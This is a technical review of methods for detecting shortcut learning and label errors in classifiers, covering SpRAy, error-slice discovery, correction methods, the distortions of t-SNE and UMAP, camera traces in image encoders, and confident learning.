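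Deleting those ten photographs would make the dataset worse. Grass would then predict "cow" every time, and a model would have no examples from which to learn that the background doesn't matter. The vote can also miss a real error. If someone had labeled one of the dogs on grass "cow", the vote wouldn't flag it, because the label would match the neighbours' labels.

A classifier that detects only grass gets 190 of the 200 photographs right, or 95%. But its accuracy in the four groups of the table is 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so its average group accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Calculating this average requires knowing the cue, which usually nobody knows in advance.

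A person looking through the grass cluster would probably notice the grass. That wouldn't prove that a given classifier uses it, because an encoder can record many features that the classifier doesn't use, such as which camera took the picture.

### Clustering what the classifier used

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which avoids this problem by clustering explanations of a classifier's decisions instead of the images themselves.

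SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image, which marks the pixels that raised or lowered the classifier's score for a class. A program makes the heatmap by passing the score back from the network's output, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit holds 8 points and two units contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 6 and 2 points. The total stays the same at each layer, so the pixels' points add up to the original score.

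The program then shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and links similar ones in a graph. In the version Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the program links each heatmap only to its nearest neighbours, and a link between two heatmaps at distance d has strength exp(−d² / 2σ²). With σ = 1, the strength is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3.

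Spectral clustering then looks for groups of heatmaps with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Let S be the matrix of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength. The program computes the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix. If the graph consists of four separate pieces, four eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links join the pieces, the four smallest eigenvalues stay close to zero, and there is a jump before the fifth. The position of the jump therefore suggests how many clusters there are. The matching eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which an algorithm such as k-means can use to group the heatmaps into clusters.

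Finally, a person looks at some images and heatmaps from each cluster and decides whether the classifier had a good reason for its answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used dataset of 9,963 photographs. One was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, and the other was a neural network. SpRAy found four clusters among the older classifier's heatmaps for "horse". In one cluster, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it had used a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags in years of using the dataset.

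The researchers could also see the tag in individual heatmaps, so this example doesn't prove that clustering was necessary. A better example is how the neural network recognised aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and discovered it only after SpRAy showed unusually distinct clusters for "aeroplane".

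Researchers often call such a model a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's reactions. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists cases in many fields, including traces that medical scanners leave in their images and patterns in language model prompts.

SpRAy can separate images that have the same label and prediction, so it is useful even when a classifier makes no mistakes. But when it compares pixel heatmaps, it compares locations in the image, which works better for a tag in a corner than for a colour that affects the whole image. Delzer and Bender point out that SpRAy can instead compare the relevance of units deeper in the network, where such features may be easier to separate.

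### Clustering the mistakes

Another approach, error-slice discovery, starts from the examples a classifier gets wrong and looks for slices, which are groups of examples that share an attribute. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by the chest drain used to treat them. These classifiers often fail on X-rays without a drain, where missing a collapsed lung could be life-threatening.

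Domino, their method, groups examples by three things at once: the representation, the true label and the classifier's prediction. It assumes that each slice has a typical region of the map, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. The fit of an example to a slice is

P(slice) × P(position | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ.

With γ = 0, only position counts, and Domino becomes an ordinary clustering method. A large γ favours groups with the same kind of mistake, even if the images have little else in common. In the example above, the five dogs on grass could form their own slice because they lie in the grass region, have the label "dog" and get the prediction "cow".

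Domino can also suggest a name for a slice. It uses an encoder such as CLIP, which places images and phrases in the same space. It subtracts the average representation of the slice's most common class from the average representation of the slice, then picks the phrase that best matches the result. For the dogs on grass, subtracting the average representation of dogs should leave something close to "grass".

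Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they knew which slice of the data a classifier handled badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs where a misleading correlation caused the errors, the first name it suggested for the slice was correct 41% of the time.

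For these correlation slices, however, a much simpler method that sorts examples by label and prediction, without using the map, found the slice more reliably. The cow and dog example suggests why. If a classifier relies on grass, the photographs labeled "dog" but predicted "cow" are exactly the five dogs on grass, so no clustering is needed. Sorting the mistakes by label and prediction is therefore a good first step in looking for a shortcut, and it takes very little work. On photographs, though, Domino did far better than competing methods when the slice was a rare subtype or had many wrong labels.

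The choice of encoder mattered here too. In photographs, the classifier's own representations were nearly 15 points worse than CLIP's at recovering slices, measured by the share of the top ten images that belonged to the slice. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier relying on a cue probably also encodes it in its representations.

Unlike SpRAy, error-slice discovery requires data that contains exceptions to the shortcut. If every cow in the test set stood on grass and every dog on a beach, a classifier that relied on grass would make no mistakes, so there would be no error slice to find.

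### From a cluster to a test

A cluster only suggests which features a classifier uses. The photographs in a grass cluster may also share daylight, a distant camera and a green tint, and viewers tend to name the most obvious feature. Clustering algorithms such as k-means also divide any dataset into as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the groups are meaningful.

A network may clearly encode a cue without using it to make decisions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) cites earlier tests in which clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

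Changing only the cue and running the classifier again shows whether the classifier uses it. If removing the cue lowers the score for a class, the classifier was using it. If adding the cue to a picture of something else changes the prediction to that class, the cue can override the rest of the picture.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the copyright tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably. The neural network's score hardly changed, which suggests that the cut itself had not spoiled the pictures. They then added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, and the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They also found that changing the padding in aeroplane pictures strongly affected the neural network's output.

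Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, planted a cue so that they would know the right answer. They added a coloured patch to photographs of cats and dogs, and in 90% of cases it was red for cats and blue for dogs. After training a small network on these, they clustered its representations at four successive layers. Each image thus had a path, which is the list of clusters it fell into on its way through the network. Nearly all of the 10,000 images they used followed one of three paths:

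| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | many other colours |

The 52 cats on the first path suggest that the network relied on the blue patch instead of learning to recognise dogs. Only two images on this path lacked a blue patch, so at least 50 of the cats had one, and the network grouped them with the dogs. The third path supports the same explanation, since it mixes cats and dogs that have no red or blue patch. Someone who saw only the labels might miss the shortcut, because the first path is 99% dogs.

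The researchers confirmed this by randomising the colours of the patches, which reduced the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing. This was an easy test for the method because the cue was vivid and the researchers knew what to look for. They also chose three clusters for the last layer after trying other numbers and seeing a third group appear.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for less artificial cues in sound recordings. They paired each of five target sounds with another sound that often occurs with it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the second sound and another on target clips that didn't.

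The method groups verbal descriptions of clips instead of positions on a map. It first silences random parts of a clip to find which ones affect the prediction, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each model's descriptions, a language model looks for ideas that recur across 30 clips from the same class. An idea counts only if it came from at least three of the six models.

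The researchers judged that a classifier had learned the cue if it did significantly better on test clips with the cue than on clips without it. Four of the five classifiers had learned their cues. The method identified three of these cues precisely, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For birds with wind it produced only "Continuous Sound", which would at least help a person know what to listen for. In the fifth case, dogs with a ticking clock, the classifier had not learned the cue, and the method correctly reported nothing about clocks. One such case is weak evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

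Some of the other descriptions were wrong or puzzling. The audio-language models described applause as an "Explosion" and a small dog's high-pitched noises as "Sneezing". They also reported a "Beep" in the applause clips, probably because the method had cut pieces of background music so short.

The test for reliance also has a weakness, because the clips with and without the cue are different recordings and one set may be easier to classify. The classifiers trained without the cue provide a check on this. The table gives recall, defined here as the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected.

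| Target and cue | Trained without cue: clips without / with it | Trained with cue: clips without / with it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Dog, clock | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Bird, wind | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Car, male speech | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.85 |

The evidence is clearest for liquids. The classifier trained without speech did equally well on clips with and without speech, while the one trained with speech scored 0.27 lower on the clips without it. The evidence is weaker for birds, because the classifier trained with wind did 0.18 better on the windy clips, but the one trained without wind also did 0.08 better on them. Nearly half of the difference may therefore come from easier recordings. For applause, the clips with laughter were harder for the classifier trained without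 it, so comparing the other classifier's scores on the two sets of clips probably understates how much it relied on laughter.

All these methods rely on a person to recognise the cue, but people cannot see some cues. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. Achara and colleagues therefore train two more classifiers, one to predict the patient's sex and one to predict the disease from balanced data, in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. For each classifier, they rank the regions of the image by importance. The audited classifier probably uses sex as a shortcut if its ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the ranking of the classifier trained on balanced data does. This method requires someone to suspect already that sex is a shortcut, and each patient's sex must be on record. A correlation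 between rankings is also weaker evidence than changing the cue and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### What happens when exceptions are rare

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under much harder conditions, along with five ways of correcting a classifier. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one known cue. For four of them, they made two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had the cue value typical of that class, which left a rare group of 10 images per class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two cue values, and only the other had a rare group of 10. They put eight images from each rare group into the training data and two into the validation data, which they used to choose settings. The fifth dataset, images of ovarian follicles, was naturally unbalanced and had larger groups.

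Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. In the symmetric version of Squares, a set of artificial images, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. The uncorrected network scored 97.5% on validation data but 51.1% on a balanced test set. In symmetric Camelyon17, the task was to detect cancer in tissue, and the shortcut was each hospital's typical colour tint. The uncorrected network scored 99.0% on validation data and 55.3% on the balanced test set.

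The researchers then used SpRAy to work out each image's cue value. The table shows how many of the images SpRAy placed in a rare group belonged there.

| Dataset | Cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling | opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | no usable clusters |
| CelebA Blond | gender | no usable clusters | no usable clusters |
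| Camelyon17 | hospital's colour tint | 73%, in one class only | 82% |
| Follicles (one version) | follicle size | 76% and 63% | – |

The result for the watermark is surprising, since SpRAy became known for finding a copyright tag. But here every picture had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. There may also have been too few similar heatmaps to form a cluster, since each class had only ten exceptions. SpRAy placed 30 faces without a smile in the rare group, but only six of them belonged there.

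Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional pictures. They made the pictures by applying t-SNE, or the similar method UMAP, to the eigenvector coordinates, a step that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added to SpRAy. They also had to try many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. For Squares, a middle layer separated the backgrounds better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed a late layer. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same clusters.

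Some of the failures may have revealed other shortcuts. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped a few images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these groupings as failures because they needed labels for the planned cue, but an auditor looking for any shortcut would want to know about them. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour.

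The five correction methods work in different ways:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's representations that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its prediction, and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

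Every method except CFKD requires a group label for each image. The table gives average group accuracy before correction and how many percentage points each method added or subtracted when the researchers supplied the true group labels.

| Dataset | Before correction (%) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
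| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
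| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Bender had also worked on CFKD before this study. DFR normally uses images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, usually only 32. The network had already memorized most of these, so there was little left to correct.

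Results were usually worse with the groups SpRAy found. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. A few results improved, which Delzer and Bender attribute to chance in choosing the settings. When a rare group has two validation images, one lucky prediction raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) does not need groups. It collects examples that a classifier has assigned to the same class, some correctly and some incorrectly. One set might contain photos of cows along with photos of dogs mistaken for cows, which probably all show grass. It then learns a few directions in representation space that are enough on their own to produce the prediction "cow". Finally, it retrains the last layer so that the classifier gets the right answer from the full representation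 but not from those directions alone.

The table shows accuracy in the worst group and how average accuracy changed from ordinary training to ShortcutProbe. The competing methods also had no group labels.

| Dataset and cue | Ordinary training | Best competing method | ShortcutProbe | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 to 95.0 |
| CelebA (gender) | 45.6 | 77.8 | 83.4 | 95.2 to 91.4 |
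| CheXpert (race and gender) | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 90.8 to 79.0 |
| MultiNLI (negation in sentences) | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 82.2 to 82.6 |
| CivilComments (mentions of social groups) | 58.5 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 92.2 to 88.5 |

These are large gains over ordinary training, but the lead over the best competing method is usually small, and on Waterbirds it is well within the variation between runs. The method also needs data that the classifier has not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training data instead, the classifier got most examples right, which left too few informative mistakes, and the worst group improved very little.

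It is also unclear how much the gains depend on finding the real shortcut. On CheXpert, the method still helped when the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, although leaving out this part of the training gave the worst result. The directions are only lists of numbers, so anyone who wants to identify the shortcut or remove it from the dataset still has to look at the examples.

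## How far can a two-dimensional picture of the data be trusted?

A two-dimensional picture shows a dataset at a glance, but it can mislead. Flattening can separate examples that are close together on the full map, and the encoder may have put examples in unhelpful positions before any flattening.

### Why flattening distorts distances

Three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Adding a fourth point at that same distance from the others requires a third dimension, where the four points form a tetrahedron. The closest arrangement on paper is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides.

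The distortion gets worse with more points. In a space with enough dimensions, 10,000 photographs can all be equally far apart. In a two-dimensional picture, the largest distance between them would have to be more than 100 times the smallest, because that many dots can't be packed more tightly. Real data are less extreme, but *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that distances in many dimensions do tend to be similar. Methods that try to preserve every distance therefore often produce a shapeless blob.

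t-SNE and UMAP, the most popular methods, have a more modest aim, which is to keep neighbours together. Even this is often impossible. Suppose a photograph has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. On paper, at most five dots can be within a given distance of a central dot while staying at least that far from one another. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for the vast majority of possible neighbour patterns, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. They get a similar result for randomly generated patterns with clear clusters. Real datasets may be more orderly than random patterns, so the theorem doesn't determine how many neighbours a particular picture misplaces.

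### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

t-SNE starts by turning distances into shares. For each photograph i, every other photograph j gets the share

exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

where d_ij is the distance between i and j. Suppose a cat photograph has two other cats at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. With σ = 1, each cat gets 45% and the dog gets 10%.

The program chooses a separate σ for each photograph so that every photograph's shares are spread over about the same number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, which equals 2 to the power of the shares' entropy. In the example it is 2.6, and it would be 3 if all three neighbours had equal shares.

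The program then computes similar shares for the dots in the picture, using 1 / (1 + distance²), and moves the dots until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible. The mismatch is the sum of p × log(p / q) over all pairs, where p is a pair's share in the data and q is its share in the picture. Drawing two neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, while drawing two distant photographs close together adds little.

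UMAP links each example to its k nearest neighbours and searches for a two-dimensional layout with similar links. It pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look tighter.

The perplexity, or k in UMAP, sets the scale of the groups a viewer sees. Low values tend to break the data into many small groups, and high values bring out larger ones. At a perplexity of 30, a common choice, a group of eight hairless cats is too small, as it would be in a neighbour vote with a large k. Each cat must give some of its shares to photographs outside the group, so the picture may merge the group with ordinary cats or with dogs.

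### Gaps, sizes and isolated points

Because σ adapts to each photograph, t-SNE spreads out crowded regions and compresses sparse ones. A hundred nearly identical photographs of cows can take up as much space on the map as a hundred very different photographs of dogs, so the size of a cluster is a poor guide to how varied its photographs are.

Gaps between clusters are unreliable too. In the cat example, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. Adding 99 to each squared distance makes the distances 10, 10 and 10.15. The shares stay the same, because the addition multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out. t-SNE therefore treats a dog that is twice as far away as the other cats the same as one that is only 1.5% farther away.

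Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that every clustered dataset has an "impostor", a dataset with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE pictures. They built an impostor for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its picture was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The theorem holds at every perplexity, so changing that setting cannot distinguish an impostor from the original.

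An impostor dataset keeps each example's neighbours in the same order, so a neighbour vote would give the same answer on both datasets. A method that uses the distances themselves would give different results. Under SelfClean's formula for label errors, the cat photograph would score 0.80 with the original distances and 0.51 with the new ones, where 0.5 means no evidence either way.

Conversely, nearly identical datasets can produce very different pictures. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different arrangements.

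t-SNE is bad at showing isolated points, which matter most to someone looking for off-topic samples. It treats every example as having close neighbours, however far away they are, and this pulls an outlier's dot towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, the gap between an outlier and the other dots is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the picture. In their experiments, it was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. When they tried t-SNE on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, it mixed the frauds in with the other records. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that plots the data along the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds separate.

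They also experimented with representations of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters in the picture intact, so a viewer would have had little sign that a third of the data were outliers. But adding 220 points in central positions halved the picture's silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The researchers designed these points to cause trouble, so pictures of ordinary data may be less fragile. In their preliminary tests, UMAP had similar problems with impostors and small changes, but a single added point disturbed it less.

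Many researchers misread these pictures. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters even when the method does not preserve them. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and interviewed researchers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025). They blame the problem mainly on limited knowledge of the methods.

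### The dispute over pictures of cells

The most heated argument about two-dimensional pictures of data has been in single-cell genomics, where biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and then plot the cells. They usually reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA first, and then to two. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found that this last step lost most of each cell's 30 nearest neighbours. The average Jaccard distance between the neighbour lists before and after the step was above 0.8, where 0 means identical lists and 1 means lists with nothing in common, so on average at most about 10 of the 30 neighbours stayed the same. In two datasets, the ratio between the largest and smallest distances within groups of cells grew 4- to 200-fold.

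The distortion could also change a practical conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells using two methods, which mixed the cells about equally well in the full space. In the UMAP pictures, one method seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

One study forced a two-dimensional picture of cell data into the shape of an elephant. On two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

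Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures score how well distances are preserved, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to do. They instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest dots. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with PCA or the elephant. No method kept as many as 40% of a cell's actual nearest neighbours. With t-SNE and UMAP, the dots near a cell were therefore usually cells of the same type, but often not those neighbours.

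One weakness of this test is that the cell types came from clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated cells of known type and reached the same conclusion. They also found that cell types looked much better separated in the pictures than in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in the full space are noisy and not worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues accept that t-SNE may filter out noise, but their impostors show that it can also make weak clusters look strong. A reader can't tell from the picture alone which has happened.

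In practice, the two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues advise against using the pictures for measurement but recommend them for forming hypotheses, which a researcher should then check in the full space. The statistician Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, also considers UMAP a powerful tool for exploration. Chari and Pachter go further and call the pictures counterproductive even for exploration. That seems too strong for data auditing, where a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. De Bodt, Kobak and colleagues list cases where pictures helped people find wrong labels, duplicated samples and clusters of retracted papers.

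### When the encoder records the camera

Checking a hypothesis in the full space won't reveal a fault in the encoder, because the original distances have the same fault as the picture. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the representations from 47 existing encoders contain information about the make of camera that took a photograph. They masked 95% of each photograph, so that its subject was unrecognisable, and trained a simple classifier to predict the make from the representation. Random guessing among the nine makes would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on captioned images, and more than 30% of the time for some of them.

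They also looked at the neighbours of complete photographs. The table shows how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone).

| Encoder | Trained on | Neighbours from the same kind of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images with captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 | images alone | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | images with labels | 57.1% |
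| DINOv2 | images alone | 54.1% |
| ViT | images with labels | 53.1% |

If both kinds of camera were equally common, an encoder that ignored the camera would score about 50%. Part of any score above that could arise because people photograph different things with their phones. To rule this out, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each encoder to search for the other photograph of the same object or scene among pictures of different ones. Every encoder did worse when those different pictures came from the same kind of camera as the first photograph, and at least one fell from near-perfect to below 85%. A search for near duplicates could likewise rank a different scene from the same camera above a true match from another camera.

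In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to the encoders' training data. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the camera help predict the caption. The encoders themselves have therefore learned these traces as a shortcut feature.

To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's pictures so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings, then trained ResNet-50 networks on versions where this link was weaker or stronger. The stronger the link, the more information the networks encoded about the JPEG settings, and also about the make of the camera, which the researchers had not linked to anything. In a further experiment with captioned web images, networks trained on data with stronger links between camera and topic were more easily affected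 by irrelevant differences in camera.

Changes to training can reduce this fault, but removing it is harder. With a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, a classifier could identify the camera's make 23.8% of the time. Adding blur, colour changes and conversion to grey during training lowered this to 21.4%, and cut the camera's effect on the search for partners from 3.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Adding a layer trained to remove JPEG traces lowered the classifier's accuracy further to 18.9%, still well above 11%. Object recognition accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%.

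A neat cluster of X-rays may therefore contain images from one scanner rather than cases of one disease. De Bodt and colleagues recommend colouring the dots by other recorded information, such as where and when each sample was collected, which can quickly reveal such a cluster.

### Rare examples that look like mistakes

A small island of dots is ambiguous because it might be eight copies of one photograph, eight scanned bills or eight hairless cats. In de Bodt and colleagues' t-SNE picture of 3,450 people's genomes, some of the smallest islands were single families, which were valid data. A rare example without an island of its own can look like a label error, as the hairless cats did in the neighbour vote.

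Distances in the full space can settle part of this by separating copies, which are almost at distance zero from one another, from eight different hairless cats. A person still has to tell the cats from the bills, as with SelfClean's off-topic ranking.

There is little evidence on how well people do this. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2021 user study by Xia and colleagues, in which t-SNE and UMAP were the best methods for identifying clusters but poor for comparing distances or densities. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, a 2018 paper, reports a study closer to an audit. Ten people used an interactive display to search a collection of handwritten digits in which the researchers had planted 3,330 wrong labels. Only two had experience with neural networks, yet the participants also found errors that were already in the original collection. The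 test was qualitative, so it is better evidence that untrained people can find real errors than of how many they miss.

### Checking what a picture suggests

The simplest check is to redraw the picture with several perplexities and with another method, such as PCA, and to distrust groups that appear only once. A group that appears repeatedly could still be weak, as the impostors show, so the next step is to compare distances inside the group with distances to its surroundings in the original representations. *DRtool* (2025) can help by checking clusters using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points.

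A second encoder tests for a different kind of error. A group of smartphone pictures might stand out with CLIP and disappear with DINOv2. But agreement between two encoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share a fault, as all 47 encoders did in the camera test. A real problem in the data may also show up with only one encoder, since the best encoder depends on the type of problem.

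Finally, an inspector should look at random examples as well as suspicious ones, preferably without knowing which are which, as the reviewers of SelfClean's rankings did. If 12 of 50 photographs in a strange-looking cluster seem mislabeled, but so do 11 of 50 random photographs, the cluster is probably no worse than the rest of the dataset.

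## Does confident learning find more real label errors than a map?

A map flags a label that differs from the labels of similar examples. Confident learning trains a classifier on the labels and flags those it confidently contradicts. People have confirmed thousands of errors that confident learning found in well-known test sets. In direct comparisons, SelfClean, a map-based method, has usually ranked real errors higher, but its developers ran those comparisons and paired confident learning with a small encoder.

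### Thresholds, counts and ranking

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's probability for each class on every example. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that each example's probabilities come from a classifier that did not train on it. Otherwise, the classifier may have memorised the wrong label. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the dataset into, say, five parts, training a classifier on four of them and applying it to the fifth, then repeating this with each of the other parts held out.

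Classifiers tend to be more confident about some classes than others, so the program sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" over all images labeled "dog":

t_dog = (1 / n_dog) × Σ P(dog), summed over the n_dog images labeled "dog".

An image counts as a dog if its probability of "dog" is at least t_dog. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts as the most probable of them. If it reaches none, the program leaves it out of the count.

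Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. An image labeled "cat" with P(dog) = 0.75 counts as a mislabeled dog. A "cat" image with P(dog) = 0.6 does not, even though "dog" is its most probable class. It doesn't count as a cat either, because P(cat) is at most 0.4.

Thresholds can also have the opposite effect. If the classifier were so unsure about dogs that the dog threshold was only 0.4, an image labeled "cat" with probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog would count as a dog.

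The counts go into a table with a row for each recorded label. Here is an example with 100 images labeled "cat" and 100 labeled "dog":

| Recorded label | Counts as cat | Counts as dog | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| dog | 6 | 54 | 40 |

The program then scales each row up to its full 100 images. The first row becomes 80 cats and 20 dogs, and the second becomes 10 cats and 90 dogs. The program therefore estimates that 30 of the 200 labels are wrong.

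To choose which 30 to flag, the program can rank the images by margin, the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. With only two classes, the margin is −0.5 for the image with P(dog) = 0.75 and −0.2 for the one with P(dog) = 0.6. Only 21 images counted as errors, so the program will flag at least nine others, and the second image may be one of them.

The table also shows which classes people confuse. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". The table also revealed that ImageNet has two classes for the same thing, a maillot. Relabeling individual pictures would not fix this, so the list of classes needs correcting.

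### When the method is certain to work

The 2019 paper proves that confident learning finds exactly the mislabeled examples if certain conditions hold:

- Mistakes depend only on the true class, so every dog has the same chance of being labeled "cat", however much it looks like one.
- The classifier's probabilities match the rates at which people assign the labels. If 30% of dogs are labeled "cat", it gives every dog a probability of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog".
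- Dogs are labeled "dog" more often than anything else, and the label "dog" is more common among dogs than among the members of any other class. The same holds for every class.

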